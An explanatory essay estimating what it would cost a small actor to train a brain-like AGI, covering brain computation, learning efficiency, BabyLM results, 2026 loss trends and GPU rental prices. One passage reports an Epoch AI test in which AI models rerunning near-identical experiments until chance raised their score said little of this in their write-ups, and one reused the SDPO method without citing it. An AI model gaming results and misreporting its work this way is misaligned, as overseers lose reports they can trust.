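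Rules this compact can still encode skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network as an artificial genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then tested the larger network, before it had any training of its own, on two tasks where random guessing would score 10 percent.

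| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color pictures | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

So the genome's small size doesn't prove that evolution supplied little knowledge. But the experiment suggests limits on what such a code can do. With the pictures, the network started from a better position than one with random parameters but learned no faster. The code for digits somewhat slowed learning to recognize clothing. The highest compression that preserved nearly all of a network's skill was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, far short of the 600,000-fold a brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues also updated the artificial genome with what each generation had learned, which real evolution can't do.

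### How much the cortex has to learn

Byrnes thinks that evolution supplied the brain's learning algorithm and its drives but very little of its knowledge. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out useless, in the sense that its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and supplies the drives.

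Byrnes accepts that the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the rates of learning are all innate, so this is not a blank-slate view. It also allows for innate behavior. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run, without needing the cortex. A learned skill can also serve an innate goal. Byrnes imagines a bird born able to judge a good song but not to sing one, which practices until it approves of the result.

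His main argument is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, although different areas handle vision, language and movement. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this. Zador also sees the cortex as many copies of a common circuit, but he concludes that animals owe their early competence more to innate structure than to any clever learning algorithm.

Brain scans of infants are the most direct evidence against Byrnes. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed 101 awake two-month-olds pictures from 12 categories. Activity in the high-level visual cortex already distinguished the categories and separated animate from inanimate things, a distinction that doesn't appear in infants' behavior until about ten months. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports that areas specialized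 for scenes respond to them before infants can crawl. According to *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture*, the long-distance connections of the visual cortex are already organized by category at birth.

None of this is decisive. Byrnes notes that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, so a two-month-old has had well over 2 million. The scene study concludes that a few weeks of passive looking may be enough. O'Doherty and colleagues found similar patterns in an artificial network, which suggests that infants could learn the categories from what they see. Byrnes's account also allows for wiring that is present at birth. Newborn animals show some abilities they can't have learned by looking. For example, newly hatched chicks prefer a pair of hens moving toward each other, but *Neural selectivity for social interactions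 in the infant brain* attributes this preference to circuits outside the cortex.

The infant evidence rules out a cortex with no innate organization, but Byrnes doesn't claim that the cortex lacks it. The evidence doesn't settle how much knowledge the cortex starts with, which affects how much someone building an AGI has to discover. If Byrnes is right, the builder needs a learning algorithm and a suitable set of drives. If Zador is closer to the truth, the builder also needs a substitute for the brain's innate structure. Cotra expects that researchers could either program this in by trial and error or use extra computation to let the system learn it.

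### Culture

Evolution can't account for everything an adult knows. Modern humans appeared a few hundred thousand years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and modern science a few hundred. For most of our history, raising a child took about as much energy as it does now but never produced a scientist. *Foom & Doom 1* cites farming, science and rockets as evidence of what one brain design can do without modification, since none has an obvious connection with life on the savannah. That is a good reason to think the design is general, but no single brain invented these things. Each scientist learned a language, had teachers, and built on results that other people had spent their lives obtaining.

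Suppose that 100 billion people have ever lived, and count twenty years of brain activity for each. Their brains did about

1e11 × 6.3e23 = 6e34 FLOP

As with evolution, most of the computation behind culture went into daily life and very little into discovery. A student needs very little computation to learn the useful part from books and teachers, so the computation that produced culture shouldn't be counted as part of an upbringing, even though an upbringing without culture would not produce an engineer.

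AI models also inherit human culture, and they take in more of it than a person does. Cotra calculates that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Llama 3.1 405B learned from 52 times as much text, or roughly 5,000 lifetimes of reading. The people who wrote that text already had human drives and an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds, so a model can also learn some of what evolution supplied by training on their writing.

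A child gets much less, but in a form better suited to learning. Parents and teachers notice mistakes, answer questions and choose the next lesson, and the child can try things out and see what happens. Text records relatively little of this. An hour with a good tutor is hard to compare with pages of text, but 5,000 lifetimes of reading is a very large advantage, and the models probably get more help from culture overall. Culture therefore doesn't explain away the brain's ability to learn from so little language.

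A small actor can acquire most of culture cheaply, because anyone can download large collections of text, but teaching may be expensive. If a brain-like AGI needed the individual attention that a child gets, its builders could spend far more on wages than on electricity.

### Having a design and finding one

A design can be small and easy to use but extremely hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes and opens a file at once, but finding it by guessing may take up to 3e38 tries. The genome is only 750 megabytes, so the brain's design is likewise compact. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write it as a program, but we can't infer from the genome's size how much work it would take to discover an equivalent.

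Biologists have had the human genome's sequence for years, but nobody can read the brain's learning algorithm from it. Cells turn the sequence into a brain through a developmental process that we only partly understand. Cotra considered whether researchers could design something equally compact, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in the networks of 2020. She doubted that they could do this soon. Even assuming they could, her median estimate for training such a system was 3e33 FLOP, 3 million times the guess for the largest runs of 2026. Most of that compute would go into learning how to learn, which evolution has already done for a child.

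| | Using the design once it is known | Finding the design |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 6.3e23 FLOP for one upbringing, if F is 1e15 | About 1e41 FLOP by Cotra's count, mostly not useful search |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 FLOP | Decades of research on neural networks, plus Meta's own experiments |
| Brain-like AGI on digital chips | 6.3e23 FLOP, if its algorithm matched the brain's | Unknown |

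A fair comparison counts the same stages of development on both sides. Comparing evolution's 1e41 FLOP with Llama's final training run makes human intelligence seem to require far more computation, because the first figure includes the search for the brain's design and the second leaves out the search for Llama's. Skeptics of low-compute AGI make a related mistake when they say that building it must take as much computation as evolution did. Engineers who knew the brain's algorithm would not have to repeat evolution's search, just as parents don't repeat it to have a child.

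The argument from 20 watts errs in the opposite direction, by understating the cost of creating the first AGI. The computation in an upbringing would take 175 megawatt-hours on chips that do 1e12 FLOP per joule, or $17,500 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But that covers only the electricity for a group that already has the algorithm. The group that creates the first AGI would also have to pay for the research to find the algorithm.

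Byrnes acknowledges this gap in *Foom & Doom 1*, writing that researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm. He doesn't take this as proof that the algorithm is complicated, since some ideas that are simple in hindsight take a long time to find. His examples include putting wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was still open when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. Still, the long record of failure makes it hard to estimate how much more time and money the search would take.

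Byrnes also guesses that, once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. Even if he is right, that estimate excludes the hardest part of the search, which comes first. A small actor could skip that part if somebody else published the algorithm. Otherwise it would have to find something that much better-funded groups have looked for and missed.

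## Looking for evidence of a better learning algorithm

The main sign that a better learning algorithm exists is that people learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 7.8 trillion words at two tokens per word, which is 78,000 times as many. The paper puts the gap between children and language models at three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures imply nearly five.

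The ratio somewhat overstates the difference, since Llama needed some of its text to learn far more facts than any teenager knows. But a teenager can follow an argument or learn a new game from a page of rules, and no model trained on only 100 million words can do these things nearly as well.

### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared the text used to train a large language model with what reaches a four-year-old through the eyes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8e7 seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers, and he allowed 10 bytes per second for each:

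child: 5.8e7 × 2e6 × 10 = 1.2e15 bytes

language model: 1e13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2e13 bytes

By these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model. In later lectures, LeCun assumed only one byte per second per fiber and used a model trained on three times as much text, which made the two totals about equal.

Either version removes the gap of nearly five orders of magnitude, but only if a byte from the eye is as useful for learning as a byte of text. Most of what the optic nerve carries is repetition, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, and some become lawyers and mathematicians. They get data from touch and sound, but at a far lower rate than vision provides. So children can't depend on vision to make up for the missing trillions of words, although it may well help sighted children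 learn what words refer to.

### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

A learner is data-efficient if it achieves a lot with little experience, and compute-efficient if it achieves a lot with few FLOP. Many methods save data by using more computation, so data efficiency does not prove compute efficiency, though people often assume it does. For example, eight networks can be trained on the same text and their predictions averaged. The average is usually better than any single network's prediction, so the eight together learn more from the same text, but training them takes eight times the computation of training one.

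The usual measure of how well a language model has learned is its loss, also called log-perplexity, where lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

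A scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 predicts the loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 1.82. A teenager's 100 million words are about 2e8 tokens, which raises the last term to 1.95. A network of any size trained on that many tokens would have a loss of at least 3.64, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 3 percent for the right token, compared with 16 percent for Llama. The formula shows why adding parameters isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out better methods, because it describes ordinary training that reads each text once.

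The brain may use a lot of computation for each word. If F is 1e15, it does about 4e23 FLOP in thirteen years, or 4e15 for every word the child has encountered. That is about 800 times the 4.9e12 FLOP per word used to train Llama. Much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving, and the ratio is only 8 if F is 1e13. But unless F is very low, the small number of words a child encounters is poor evidence that the brain learns with little computation.

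AI companies also have little reason to save text when chips cost more. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of training computation, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Part of the gap between the amount of text a teenager and a frontier model learn from is therefore due to a business decision.

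### Training on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants train on fewer than 100 million words in one standard track and fewer than 10 million in the other, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 round added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. The English text includes transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia.

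Entrants may go through the text ten times, so a model on the 100-million-word track can read a billion words in total. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this total exposure from the amount of unique text. The rules don't limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Recursive transformers run the same layers several times, which is another way to use more computation on the same text.

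That paper also describes the model that won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025. It learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and the way those words were chosen changed during training. Hiding different words on each pass produces many training examples from one sentence, which suits a model that has to train on the same text repeatedly.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) shows how much language models can learn from 100 million words. Its entries learn how to split words into pieces during training, whereas most models use a fixed list of tokens. The table compares them with two ordinary networks trained on the same text. BLiMP tests grammar by pairing a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect one. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, and the third test measures how well the model keeps track of objects as they move. The average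 covers six tests.

| Model | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) | Tracking objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 | 74.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 50.6 |
| SubSegGPT | 78.2 | 51.7 | 16.1 | 50.8 |
| DeBERTa | 74.0 | 52.4 | 17.5 | 49.4 |
| SubSegDeBERTa | 78.2 | 55.4 | 22.3 | 53.7 |

All four models learned a lot of grammar, though people agree with the expected answers on BLiMP about nine times in ten. On world knowledge the models did little better than guessing, and three of the four scored below chance at tracking objects. A five-year-old knows basic facts about the world and can keep track of objects. These results fit LeCun's view that children learn how the world works mostly from sources other than language. They also fit the view that children have a better learning algorithm, since a thirteen-year-old who reads a lot picks up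 many facts from text alone.

These models used very little computation. If a network has 100 million parameters, a common size in this competition, ten passes through the text take about

6 × 1e8 × 2e9 = 1.2e18 FLOP

One RTX 4090 at its peak rate could do that computation in four hours. At an F of 1e15, a teenager's brain has done more than 300,000 times as much. BabyLM has therefore matched the number of words a child gets but used far less computation, so we can't tell from its low scores whether known methods would do much better with more computation.

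### The same text with more computation

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) addresses that question directly. It fixes the training text at 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a teenager has encountered, and looks for the best result achievable with unlimited computation. The obvious approach is to train bigger networks and make more passes over the text, but this soon fails because the network starts to memorize the text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

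Two changes helped: penalizing large parameter values much more strongly, which discourages memorizing, and training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. The best penalty was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the networks grew. Extrapolated to unlimited computation, the method with both changes would do as well as the standard recipe trained on about five times as much text.

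The extra computation was needed mainly for training. A single network, one-eighth the size of the group and trained to imitate it, kept 83 percent of the benefit from averaging. A small actor with little data and plenty of computing power could use the same method.

A fivefold saving in data is large for the field but small next to a 78,000-fold gap. If the results carry over to larger amounts of text, they suggest that developers could use several times less data when they had a reason to, but that known ways of using more computation fall far short of closing the gap. The rest could come from an undiscovered learning algorithm, but it could just as well come from the senses, innate structure, or people talking back to a child and choosing what to teach next.

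### Where recent gains have come from

If researchers were already finding much better learning algorithms, those algorithms should be reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of skill. Patel and Han tried to measure this. They took one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

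Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. The recipes alone improved by only 24 percent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain would take 32 years.

That probably understates progress in algorithms. Patel and Han think recent designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, and runs of 1e19 FLOP are too small to show that benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Dividing a model into experts might save only 10 percent of the computation in a run of 1e20 FLOP but make a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, a developer with little compute can read about frontier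 methods and still gain little from them.

In November 2026 OpenAI released much better data on the largest runs. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained on text but haven't gone through the later stages of training. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent.

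Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before.

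An algorithmic breakthrough is one possible explanation. A more mundane one, from the forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed its problems and applied all at once the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the earlier years similarly, noting that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the models improved through later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test text was small.

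The chart doesn't show which of these explanations is right because it plots loss against release date rather than training computation, so Raschka would like to see the same plot against FLOP. If the loss fell at constant computation, OpenAI found better methods, but if the runs were ten times larger, it may mostly have bought more chips. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own falling loss curve, also plotted over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

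The 2026 record shows that pretraining had not stalled, but it is only weak evidence of better algorithms and provides no evidence about data efficiency. Pachocki expects more progress, and thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

### Byrnes's case for a simple core

Pachocki believes that the intelligence of modern AI comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a lot of data, and that most other techniques only harness it. Byrnes also believes that intelligence has a simple core, but thinks language models lack it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he notes that a person can found a company that grows to a billion dollars a year in revenue, or learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning the brain first. He expects language models will never do such things by themselves, however much their developers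 add.

Byrnes therefore argues that the brain uses a different kind of algorithm, and a fairly simple one, since it fits in the genome and the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units. We can't work out from today's scaling laws how much computation it would need. A 2020 study plotted loss against size for transformers and for an older type of network, and found different curves. Byrnes expects the next algorithm to have its own curve, and guesses that it could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the training computation that language models used in 2022.

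That guess depends heavily on F. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models published in 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2.5e21. The table compares this with the computation in an upbringing.

| F (FLOP/s) | Computation in an upbringing | Compared with Byrnes's 2.5e21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6.3e21 FLOP | 2.5 times as much |
| 1e15 | 6.3e23 FLOP | 250 times as much |
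| 1e17 | 6.3e25 FLOP | 25,000 times as much |

At an F of 1e15, the brain used a quarter as much computation as PaLM. It would still be a far better learner, since PaLM was not an AGI, but it wouldn't be an example of general intelligence from 2.5e21 FLOP. To be one, it would need an F of about 4e12, which is below Carlsmith's plausible range. Byrnes can accept that, because he thinks an AGI could skip the work of imitating neurons and would need only about 1e11 FLOP/s. His numbers are consistent, since an RTX 4090 at its peak rate would do 2.5e21 FLOP in just under a year. But the brain is evidence for a thousandfold saving only if one already accepts his low estimate of how much it computes. The difference between the two curves from 2020 shows that algorithms can differ in efficiency, but it gives no reason to expect a factor of a thousand.

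The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. His examples of simple ideas that came late include Bitcoin, a baseball bat with a thicker barrel that players adopted in 2025, and Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion among statisticians. But hardly anyone was paid to look for a better bat, while companies have spent billions looking for better learning algorithms. His best comparison is the Riemann hypothesis, because able people have tried and failed to prove it for well over a century.

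In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. This supports Byrnes's point that a long record of failure doesn't put an answer out of reach, but it fits poorly with the rest of his case. In 2025 he expected language models to help find the new algorithm only as useful tools, the way programming libraries and online archives do. Systems that can settle the most famous problem in mathematics seem to be more than that kind of tool.

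In an interview in early 2026, before most of that year's mathematical results, Byrnes had already adjusted his position. He no longer said that language models would plateau, because chess programs haven't plateaued either and still can't do anything but play chess. He now claimed that in some respects language models will never match a brain. He admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what they could do. He expected them to struggle most in areas that are new to everyone, where there are no books or specially commissioned training data.

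A proof that nobody had found before is only partly new territory, because mathematics has an enormous literature and a computer can check each step of a formal proof, so a model can practice without a teacher. Byrnes can still say that starting a business or founding a new science is different. But the line he drew between what language models can and can't do has moved, and each such move weakens a claim about what they will never do.

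Byrnes also makes an argument about learning over long periods. A person builds on what she worked out last year, but he argues that a language model that trains on its own conclusions will also train on its mistakes, become more confident in them, and eventually get worse. Others have replied that models could run experiments, have people review the results, and then train only on the finished work, much as students learn from textbooks rather than their professors' lab notes. Companies can test this by experiment, and Byrnes expects an answer soon.

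### Whether AI could find the algorithm

A learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, because the only way to find out whether it works is to train a model with it, and the results are noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do research on learning algorithms from start to finish. The researchers chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then took two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, gave each 3,000 GPU-hours, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

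On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the part that followed the rules achieved only 15 percent. Sol also seems to have copied the idea from earlier work. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and they said little or nothing about this in their write-ups.

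Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but none matched the original method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, without citing the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments.

This is one task, and the models tested were no longer the best available by the end of 2026. But SDPO is a modest refinement of a known kind of training, and a new learning algorithm on the scale Byrnes imagines would be a much larger discovery. The test used as much computation as 1,000 chips perform in three hours, so a small actor could have models run many such searches. In October 2026 the obstacle was the models' judgment about which experiments to run and which results to believe, rather than chips.

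### Hinton's opposite view

In 2023, Hinton came to suspect that the brain's learning algorithm is worse than backpropagation, which is used to train language models. Backpropagation works backward from each error to calculate how much every parameter contributed to it, so that gradient descent can adjust them all. Hinton had spent decades looking for a way the brain might do something similar. He then noticed that a language model with at most a trillion connections knew far more than any person, even though a human brain has about 100 trillion. This suggested to him that backpropagation is better at packing knowledge into connections.

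He also rejected the usual reply that people learn from far fewer examples. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples too. An adult who learns quickly is drawing on years of earlier learning, so it is unfair to compare that adult with an untrained network.

The brain has 250 times as many synapses as Llama has parameters. Llama learned from about 39 tokens for each parameter, while a teenager has some 500,000 synapses for every token of language they have encountered. In lectures, Hinton has described the brain and language models as solutions to different problems. The brain has a huge number of connections but little time, so it has to learn as much as it can from each experience. Language models are trained on almost unlimited text but have limited memory, so training has to fit as much as possible into each connection.

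The comparison has weaknesses. Most synapses do something other than store facts, and if Byrnes is right that the brain keeps many copies of the same information, counting synapses exaggerates its capacity. Knowing more facts is also different from inventing a science. Still, Hinton and Byrnes could both be right, since backpropagation could store more information per connection while the brain learns more per word.

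Their views have different consequences for a small actor. If Byrnes is right, the brain's data efficiency comes from a procedure that would run on a gaming card. If it comes from having 100 trillion cheap connections, it belongs largely to the hardware. By Olin-Ammentorp's count those connections hold 59 terabytes, and a chip owner would have to pay for all of that memory. The computation would be affordable. Training a network with 1e14 parameters on a teenager's words, read once, would take

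6 × 1e14 × 2e8 = 1.2e23 FLOP

or about a three-hundredth of Llama's training. But a network in training usually needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to hold the parameter itself and a record of recent changes. That comes to 1.6 million gigabytes, or more than 5,500 Rubin GPUs, several times what a small actor can rent.

### Results that would separate these views

Smaller versions of that last experiment would test Hinton's explanation. Researchers could hold the text at 100 million words and keep increasing the number of connections, using strong penalties to stop the large network from memorizing. The 2022 scaling law and the 2025 experiments both predict that the gains will stop well before the network matches a teenager. If the network came close to a teenager instead, the brain's ability to learn from less data would come mainly from its size, and no new algorithm would be needed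 to explain it.

Testing LeCun's explanation requires a different experiment, in which a network learns from years of video and sound recorded from a child's point of view, with only the words the child heard. If the explanation is right, this network should do much better than the BabyLM models on world knowledge and on tracking objects. If it scored about the same, the networks would more likely be lacking a better algorithm, innate structure, or the chance to act and be corrected.

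The most persuasive result for Byrnes would be a small training run, starting from scratch and using about 1e21 or 1e22 FLOP, that produced abilities language models reach only with hundreds of times more compute. A thousand gaming cards could do 2.5e21 FLOP in a working day, so thousands of groups could already run the experiment if they knew what to try. Even a thirtyfold gain at that scale would be far outside the pattern Patel and Han found. The gain would also have to hold up in larger runs, since a method that does better at small scale can lose its lead later.

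The strongest evidence against him would be a language model that works for months in a field with no written record, keeps learning from what it finds, and ends up running a business or a research program without anyone having to rescue it. If models keep setting records in mathematics but fail at this for years, even as their loss keeps falling, his distinction will look much better than it did at the end of 2026.

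## Working out what a small actor could afford on digital chips

If somebody published a learning algorithm that needed no more computation than a brain does, a small actor could rent chips and run it through the equivalent of one human upbringing. The price would depend on how much computation an upbringing involves, how much a chip does in an hour, and the hourly rent. Nobody has such an algorithm, so this price covers only the final training run of a group that already knows exactly what to run.

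### The price of an upbringing

Nvidia's H100 suits this calculation because its working speed and rental price are well documented. Each H100 in Meta's main Llama training run did about 4e14 FLOP/s.

Two dollars an hour was a reasonable rent to assume in 2025, but prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity for immediate rental had sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. The rise may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November.

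At an F of 1e15 and $2.74 an hour, an upbringing costs

6.3e23 / 4e14 = 1.6e9 seconds, or about 440,000 GPU-hours

440,000 × $2.74 = $1.2 million

| F (FLOP/s) | GPU-hours | Rent | Time on 1,000 GPUs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 4,400 | $12,000 | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 1e15 | 440,000 | $1.2 million | 18 days | 50 years |
| 1e17 | 44 million | $120 million | 5 years | 5,000 years |

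The middle row would cost about $0.9 million at $2 an hour and about $1.5 million at the advertised price. The rental price matters much less than F, which changes the bill 10,000-fold. With $10 million, a small actor could pay for one upbringing if F were no higher than about 8e15. If F were 1e13, a hobbyist could pay for one.

The table assumes that the new algorithm would use GPUs as efficiently as Meta's largest run did. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model took about as much computation as an upbringing, but it used 1.46 million GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as it would have needed at the rate of 4e14. Renting that much time would cost $4 million.

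A brain-like algorithm might use GPUs much less efficiently. If sparse connections waste as many operations as one of Byrnes's commenters expects, every price in the table would be 1,000 times higher, and the middle row would come to $1.2 billion.

### Electricity's share of the bill

An H100 and its share of the data center draw about 1,280 watts, by Epoch AI's method. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 440,000 GPU-hours would cost

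440,000 × 1.28 × $0.10 = $56,000

or about 5 percent of the rent. If the H100 used as little energy as a brain for the same computation but cost as much to build and house, the bill would fall from $1.2 million to about $1.14 million.

At an F of 1e15, the brain gets 160 times as much computation from a joule as these chips do. This difference adds little to a small actor's costs, because most of the rent goes toward the chips and the buildings, equipment and staff around them. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to an overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while the electricity to run an H100 for a year costs about $1,100.

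By the same arithmetic, an analog or neuromorphic chip that used a thousandth of the energy would save the renter about 5 percent, plus something for simpler cooling and power supplies. To make a large difference, the chip itself would also have to cost less per operation, which its makers would have to prove separately.

A cheap brain-like chip would also have to be on the market, because a group with $10 million can't design and manufacture an advanced chip of its own and would have no use for a laboratory prototype. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that Google, Meta and Amazon develop their own AI hardware, and that their internal teams probably get it earlier and at lower cost than outside customers. A brain-like chip might therefore reach the largest developers first.

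### What the price leaves out

Finishing a twenty-year upbringing in 18 days means learning 400 times as fast as a child. A program can read or watch video at that speed, but it can't talk with human teachers or handle real objects that fast. A group could instead have many copies learn different things at the same time and combine the results, if the algorithm allows it. Or it could raise the system at human speed on two or three H100s for the same total rent, but few groups would wait twenty years.

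Memory could increase the number of GPUs needed at once without increasing the total rent. Depending on which estimate of the brain's storage is right, the system might fit on a couple of H100s or need 20,000 of them during training. With 20,000, the computation would take 22 hours, so the rent would still be $1.2 million if every chip stayed busy. But a small actor would have to find somebody willing to rent it 20,000 connected GPUs for a day.

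Failed runs are a more ordinary expense. If F is 1e15, $10 million pays for eight full attempts at the ideal rate, or two or three at the rate of Meta's smallest model. Eight attempts isn't many for a kind of system nobody has built. If F is 1e13, the same money pays for more than 800, which makes trial and error realistic.

A small actor would also have to pay for research. At the developers Ostrovsky describes, the final run took less than a quarter of the research computation. At that ratio, the small actor's total bill would rise from $1.2 million to at least $4.8 million, which it could still afford. But those developers were improving a method they already knew would work, so the ratio is a poor guide to the cost of finding a new one.

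A small actor could afford many individual experiments. The 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI gave each model in its test of automated research would rent for about $8,000, so $10 million would pay for about 1,200 such projects. Staff would take up far more of the budget. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year with overhead, the 30 person-years that Byrnes allows for developing the method would cost $9 million, nearly the whole budget. That work would begin only after somebody had found the basic idea.

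Large developers can afford far more failures. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. At that rate, a small actor's entire $10 million would last a little over two hours. Much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, but even 1 percent of the total would match the small actor's budget every nine days.

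### How an efficiency gain spreads

Pilz and colleagues provide a simple model of what happens when training becomes cheaper. It links the money a developer spends, i, to the performance of the resulting model, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance, and a better learning algorithm would raise it for everyone who had that algorithm.

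An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which also helps the groups that were already ahead.

To see the consequence, suppose a new algorithm needs a thousandth of the computation. A small actor's $10 million pays for about 5e24 FLOP, while the largest runs of 2026 may use 1e27. Measured by how much computation the old algorithm would need to do as well, their runs become

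small actor: 5e24 × 1,000 = 5e27 FLOP

large developer: 1e27 × 1,000 = 1e30 FLOP

The small actor can now train a better model than any that existed before the discovery. The large developer still has 200 times as much effective computation, so its new model is even better. In this theoretical model, every important ability therefore appears first at the largest developers, then spreads to medium-sized companies and finally to individuals.

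This simple version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The leaders' spending has grown rapidly, which widens their lead. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by late 2026, while a small actor's $10 million still buys about as much as it did in 2023. Leaders also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Other groups may learn such methods only through leaks, by hiring people who know them, or by discovering them independently.

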